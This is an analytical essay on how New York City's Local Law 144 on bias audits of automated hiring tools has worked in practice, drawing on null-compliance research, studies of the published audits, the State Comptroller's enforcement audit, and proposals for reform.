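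The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit. The true number of notices may be higher, because the students could not see those sent only after someone applies. But the list included employers the researchers already knew had published audits, which probably raised the number of audits they found.

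The study does not show that 95 percent of these employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have used it in a way the law doesn't cover, because DCWP's rules apply only if an employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Two companies might buy the same program to score job applicants. One bases half of its decision on the program's score and a quarter each on the CV and an interview. The other gives all three equal weight. The first company needs an audit and the second doesn't, although a biased score could keep someone from getting a job at either. Only the companies know how much weight they give the score, and outsiders can't easily check.

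Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt, has misread the law, is still looking for an auditor, or is hiding a bad result. Researchers can therefore count the employers that visibly comply but can't calculate what share of covered employers they represent. Of the 26 companies that answered the team's emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

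Some employers are probably hiding bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below the 0.8 guideline. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it. The interviews can't show how common this is, but they are a reason to doubt that the published results are representative.

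An employer with a ratio of 0.75 also has a reason not to publish it, because someone suing the employer could use it as evidence. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation could cost at most $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case could cost far more, although the settlement they cite was for $365,000. The comparison matters less if nobody collects the fines, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote *Auditing the Audits*.

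### What 116 audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues studied the audits that employers and software suppliers did publish. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, dating from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city kept no public collection, and some companies replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address.

In this larger set, 53 percent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is a share of audits, so it cannot be compared directly with the earlier study's nine low ratios out of 386. Reports in that study contained about 30 ratios each, and an audit needs only one low ratio to be among the 53 percent. With so many comparisons, some low ratios will also arise by chance, especially in small groups. All the low ratios involved race or a combination of race and sex, and none came from comparing women with men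 overall.

The published ratios also leave out everyone whose sex or race the auditor did not know. Such gaps affected 83 percent of the audits, and in several of them the people left out far outnumbered those included. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest ratios that the missing people could produce. If *s* people from a group passed out of *a* who applied, and *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between

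s/(a+x) and (s+x)/(a+x)

The table applies this to the earlier example, with another 200 applicants whose sex is unknown. The men's rate stays at 40 percent.

| The 200 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 0.75 |
| All women, and none passed | 300 of 1,200 (25%) | 0.63 |
| All women, and all passed | 500 of 1,200 (42%) | 1.04 |

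The same audit is therefore compatible with either a serious disadvantage or a slight advantage for women. In the audits that gave enough information for the calculation, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

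For software that gives scores instead of a yes or no, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This is simple to calculate, but few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 480 of 1,000 women and 520 of 1,000 men score above the median. The audit would report a near-equal ratio of 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 100 top scorers, and 30 of them are women, the ratio for interviews is 3 percent divided by 7 percent, or 0.43.

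Some audits are even less informative about real hiring. When an employer has too little data of its own, an auditor may use test data, as 16 percent of the reports did. In at least one case, the auditor made up the applicants' scores with a random number generator. The law also lets an employer rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same software, even if little or none of that data comes from the employer's own hiring. Audits posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appeared to share results from the same analyses. A candidate reading Pfizer's audit could not tell how much of it reflected Pfizer's own hiring.

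One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic information about the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor reported a failure. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation with a stake in stronger rules, but the team published its data and code so others could check the results.

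### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller's office published an audit on 2 December 2025 of how well the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The fullest of several outside accounts is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account gives the same main figures.

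DCWP had mostly waited for complaints, and it received two in the whole period (Hoodline, 2026). According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, people can report an employer that used a tool without the required audit. But a rejected candidate would first have to know that software was involved, and an employer that ignores the law sends no notice. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75 percent never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

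DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. A single company could account for more than one of these.

The choice of companies matters more than the exact number. DCWP took the 32 companies from lists compiled at Cornell and the ACLU, so all of them had published something. The review left out employers that posted nothing, and an employer with a damaging result had good reason not to post it.

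DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Two complaints in two years would fit that view, but also a helpline that loses most of its calls. The agency agreed to carry out ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding breaches without relying on complaints, although either could have tested its claim.

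In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency's former commissioner had already offered the city council an explanation for the weak enforcement, saying that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Wright and colleagues say the law does not let the agency investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's office concluded that it does.

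### How organisations come to define their own duties

Sociologists of law described a similar pattern long before software audits existed. Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination but said little about what employers had to do. Personnel managers and company lawyers filled the gap with written policies, training and complaint procedures. These became so common that having them came to count as obeying the law. Eventually judges began to treat such policies as evidence that an employer was fair, often without asking whether they worked.

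Edelman called this *legal endogeneity*, meaning that the content of a law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to control. The legal scholar Ari Waldman later applied the idea to technology companies and privacy law. Companies appoint privacy officers and complete assessments, and regulators may accept these as proof that people's data are safe.

The early stages of this process are visible in New York. One employer posted a bias audit under a long disclaimer saying that it did not believe the law covered its software. Others told candidates that they did not rely solely on software, apparently in the mistaken belief that this exempted them. In each case the employer decided what the law meant, and candidates had no formal way to challenge the decision.

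The last stage, in which courts accept the employers' view of the law, had not happened when Wright and colleagues wrote, because no court had yet interpreted the law. The closest parallel is DCWP's review, which accepted 31 of 32 companies' published audits. But an agency short of money and expertise might have missed the same problems without sharing the employers' view. More staff would help an agency that lacks resources, but one that has come to see a posted document as compliance might use them only to process more documents.

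Employers also choose and pay the auditors. The law requires an auditor to have no financial stake in the company or the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the client. Three firms produced more than half of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

Wright and colleagues cite an experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their readings with a second measurement. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. Fairness in hiring is harder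 to measure a second time than pollution, but New York could adopt random assignment and central payment without settling what fairness means.

The audits also focus on what is easy to count. They cover sex, race and ethnicity, for which American employers already have standard categories, but not disability, age or pregnancy. Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This is statistically sound, because ratios for tiny groups are unstable, but it accounted for the 20 percent of ratios missing from the reports that Wright and colleagues read. Most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups. The impact ratios in the reports therefore don't show how the tools treated the groups left out.

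### The case for a weak law

Defenders of such rules can point to interviews by Reuel and colleagues, which suggested that companies often don't test for social effects unless they have to. Even if a law leads to a few dozen flawed audits, that is more than most employers would have published without it.

Wright and colleagues take a similar view, despite their criticism. They think the law is most likely to help by making employers consider what their software does and whether they need it. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That reduces algorithmic bias by definition, but it may not reduce discrimination, because the company's recruiters still choose among the applicants and nobody audits their decisions.

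Published audits also give outsiders evidence to examine. Without them, Gerchick and colleagues could not have discovered the random scores or calculated the effect of missing data. The Comptroller's most damaging finding depended on lists that researchers had compiled from these audits. Few job seekers will read an audit (the students clicked through 17 to 19 pages in a typical search and usually found nothing), but journalists, campaigners and state auditors can read them on their behalf.

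The studies have also made it much clearer how to amend a weak law. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that scores or ranks candidates, whatever weight an employer says it gives the score, which would end most of the uncertainty about who has to comply. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcement agency before using a tool, and having the agency publish all the audits in one place. These changes don't require agreement on what makes hiring fair.

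Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, which is more debatable. They admit that any minimum would be arbitrary. In the example above, the employer could reach 0.8 by passing 20 more women, without finding out why the software ranked women lower or whether its scores had anything to do with the job.

### New York in 2026

New York's enforcement may be changing. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP at the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, says the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given the agency more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Wright and colleagues had hoped the law would prompt roughly this kind of reflection, but the advice comes three years late and in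 response to a new commissioner.

Levine, however, has little faith in laws like Local Law 144. In *Remarks as Prepared* (2026), a speech to a law symposium in April, he rejected the idea that "the solution to vast power asymmetries is more disclosure". He prefers clear limits, such as the city's minimum pay for app-based delivery workers, now more than $22 an hour. The agency can enforce the minimum without understanding the algorithm that assigns deliveries, and this year it announced that it had recovered nearly $5 million from three companies.

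The comparison is a good argument against relying on candidates to protect themselves. It is less helpful as a model for hiring, because pay is measured in dollars and everyone can see when it is too low. Levine's examples of success involved pay, work schedules, and fees, so they don't show how the agency would prove that an employer's software was biased. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that by October, Levine was emphasising the enforcement of existing laws against AI companies. Local Law 144 is one of the few existing laws written specifically for AI.

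City councillors have proposed a separate office to handle complaints about AI. According to Hoodline, it would run an online complaint portal, inform the public and recommend enforcement to other agencies. This would address the lost phone calls, but it would not help candidates who never learn that software assessed them.

New York City has a similar difficulty with its own software. City & State (2026) reports that the Comptroller criticised the city in August for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. The list may have grown because agencies reported more honestly or because they used more tools, and there is no way to tell which from self-reports alone.

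### Who writes the rules

Much of what went wrong with Local Law 144 goes back to how DCWP defined the tools it covers. The law applies to software that will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and DCWP had to decide what that meant. In *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, Data & Society warned that the draft rule's definition was too narrow. Researchers from the institute later worked on the *Null Compliance* study, so they were partly testing the institute's own prediction.

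Others wanted the law to cover less. In DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, the consultant Brad Schneider argued that companies need tests because they have far too many applicants to interview them all. He feared that the law could cover virtually any test, and asked the city to limit it to those based on AI and machine learning. His concern is reasonable for a law aimed at new technology, but an old-fashioned questionnaire can also reject one group more often than another, and this harms the rejected candidates just as much.

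Gerchick and colleagues, drawing on *Auditing Work*, say that industry lobbying helped to shape both the definition and the short list of protected groups. Edelman's account begins with employers interpreting the vague words of an existing law, but in New York they also influenced the wording.

The same question arises over technical standards, which often determine what a law means in practice. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 organisations, to help develop guidelines for measuring AI. Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025), in *Troubling translation*, used it as one of two case studies of how social researchers try to influence policy. People often tell such researchers to "translate" their findings into language that officials can use. Oduro and colleagues argue that influence depends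 on lasting relationships between researchers, officials and people who put policy into practice, not only on clear writing.

If they are right, letting anyone take part will not give everyone equal influence. A large company can pay people to attend every meeting and get to know the officials, while a sociologist has to fit meetings around teaching and a tenants' group may never hear about them. Tech Policy Press's *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators*, a commentary on the consortium, says that industry's dominance there has a chilling effect.

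Two case studies and a commentary can't establish how much the social researchers' proposals would have changed the guidelines. Someone could investigate this by comparing successive drafts with each side's comments. *Troubling translation* has four authors, three of whom also work at Data & Society, which wants governments to employ more people with their skills. Still, a standards body needs the knowledge that company engineers have, so who pays for the others to attend is a bigger practical issue than whether to admit the engineers.

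### Audits of the developers

Newer state laws place duties on the companies that build the most powerful models. Illinois passed one in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large developers of such models to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

The Illinois law should largely avoid null compliance. Only a few well-known companies train models of this kind, so a missing audit would be much easier to notice than it is among thousands of New York employers. Auditors would also deal directly with the company that built the system. In New York, the duty falls on employers, who mostly lease their software and often can't give an auditor the data needed to examine it.

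It is more doubtful that such audits will cover social harms. California's SB 53, an earlier law on the same group of developers, is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If Illinois's auditors use a similar definition, a model that helps thousands of employers wrongly reject applicants in separate decisions would not count as a catastrophic risk.

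There are good reasons to treat catastrophes separately. The developer is often the only party able to prevent them, and an audit that tried to cover every harm might examine none of them well. But the developer's auditor will not see how much weight a recruiter in New York gives to a score. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations that use AI to make that kind of inquiry, but not ordinary private employers. An American job seeker therefore still depends on laws like Local Law 144, and on somebody noticing when an employer posts no audit results.
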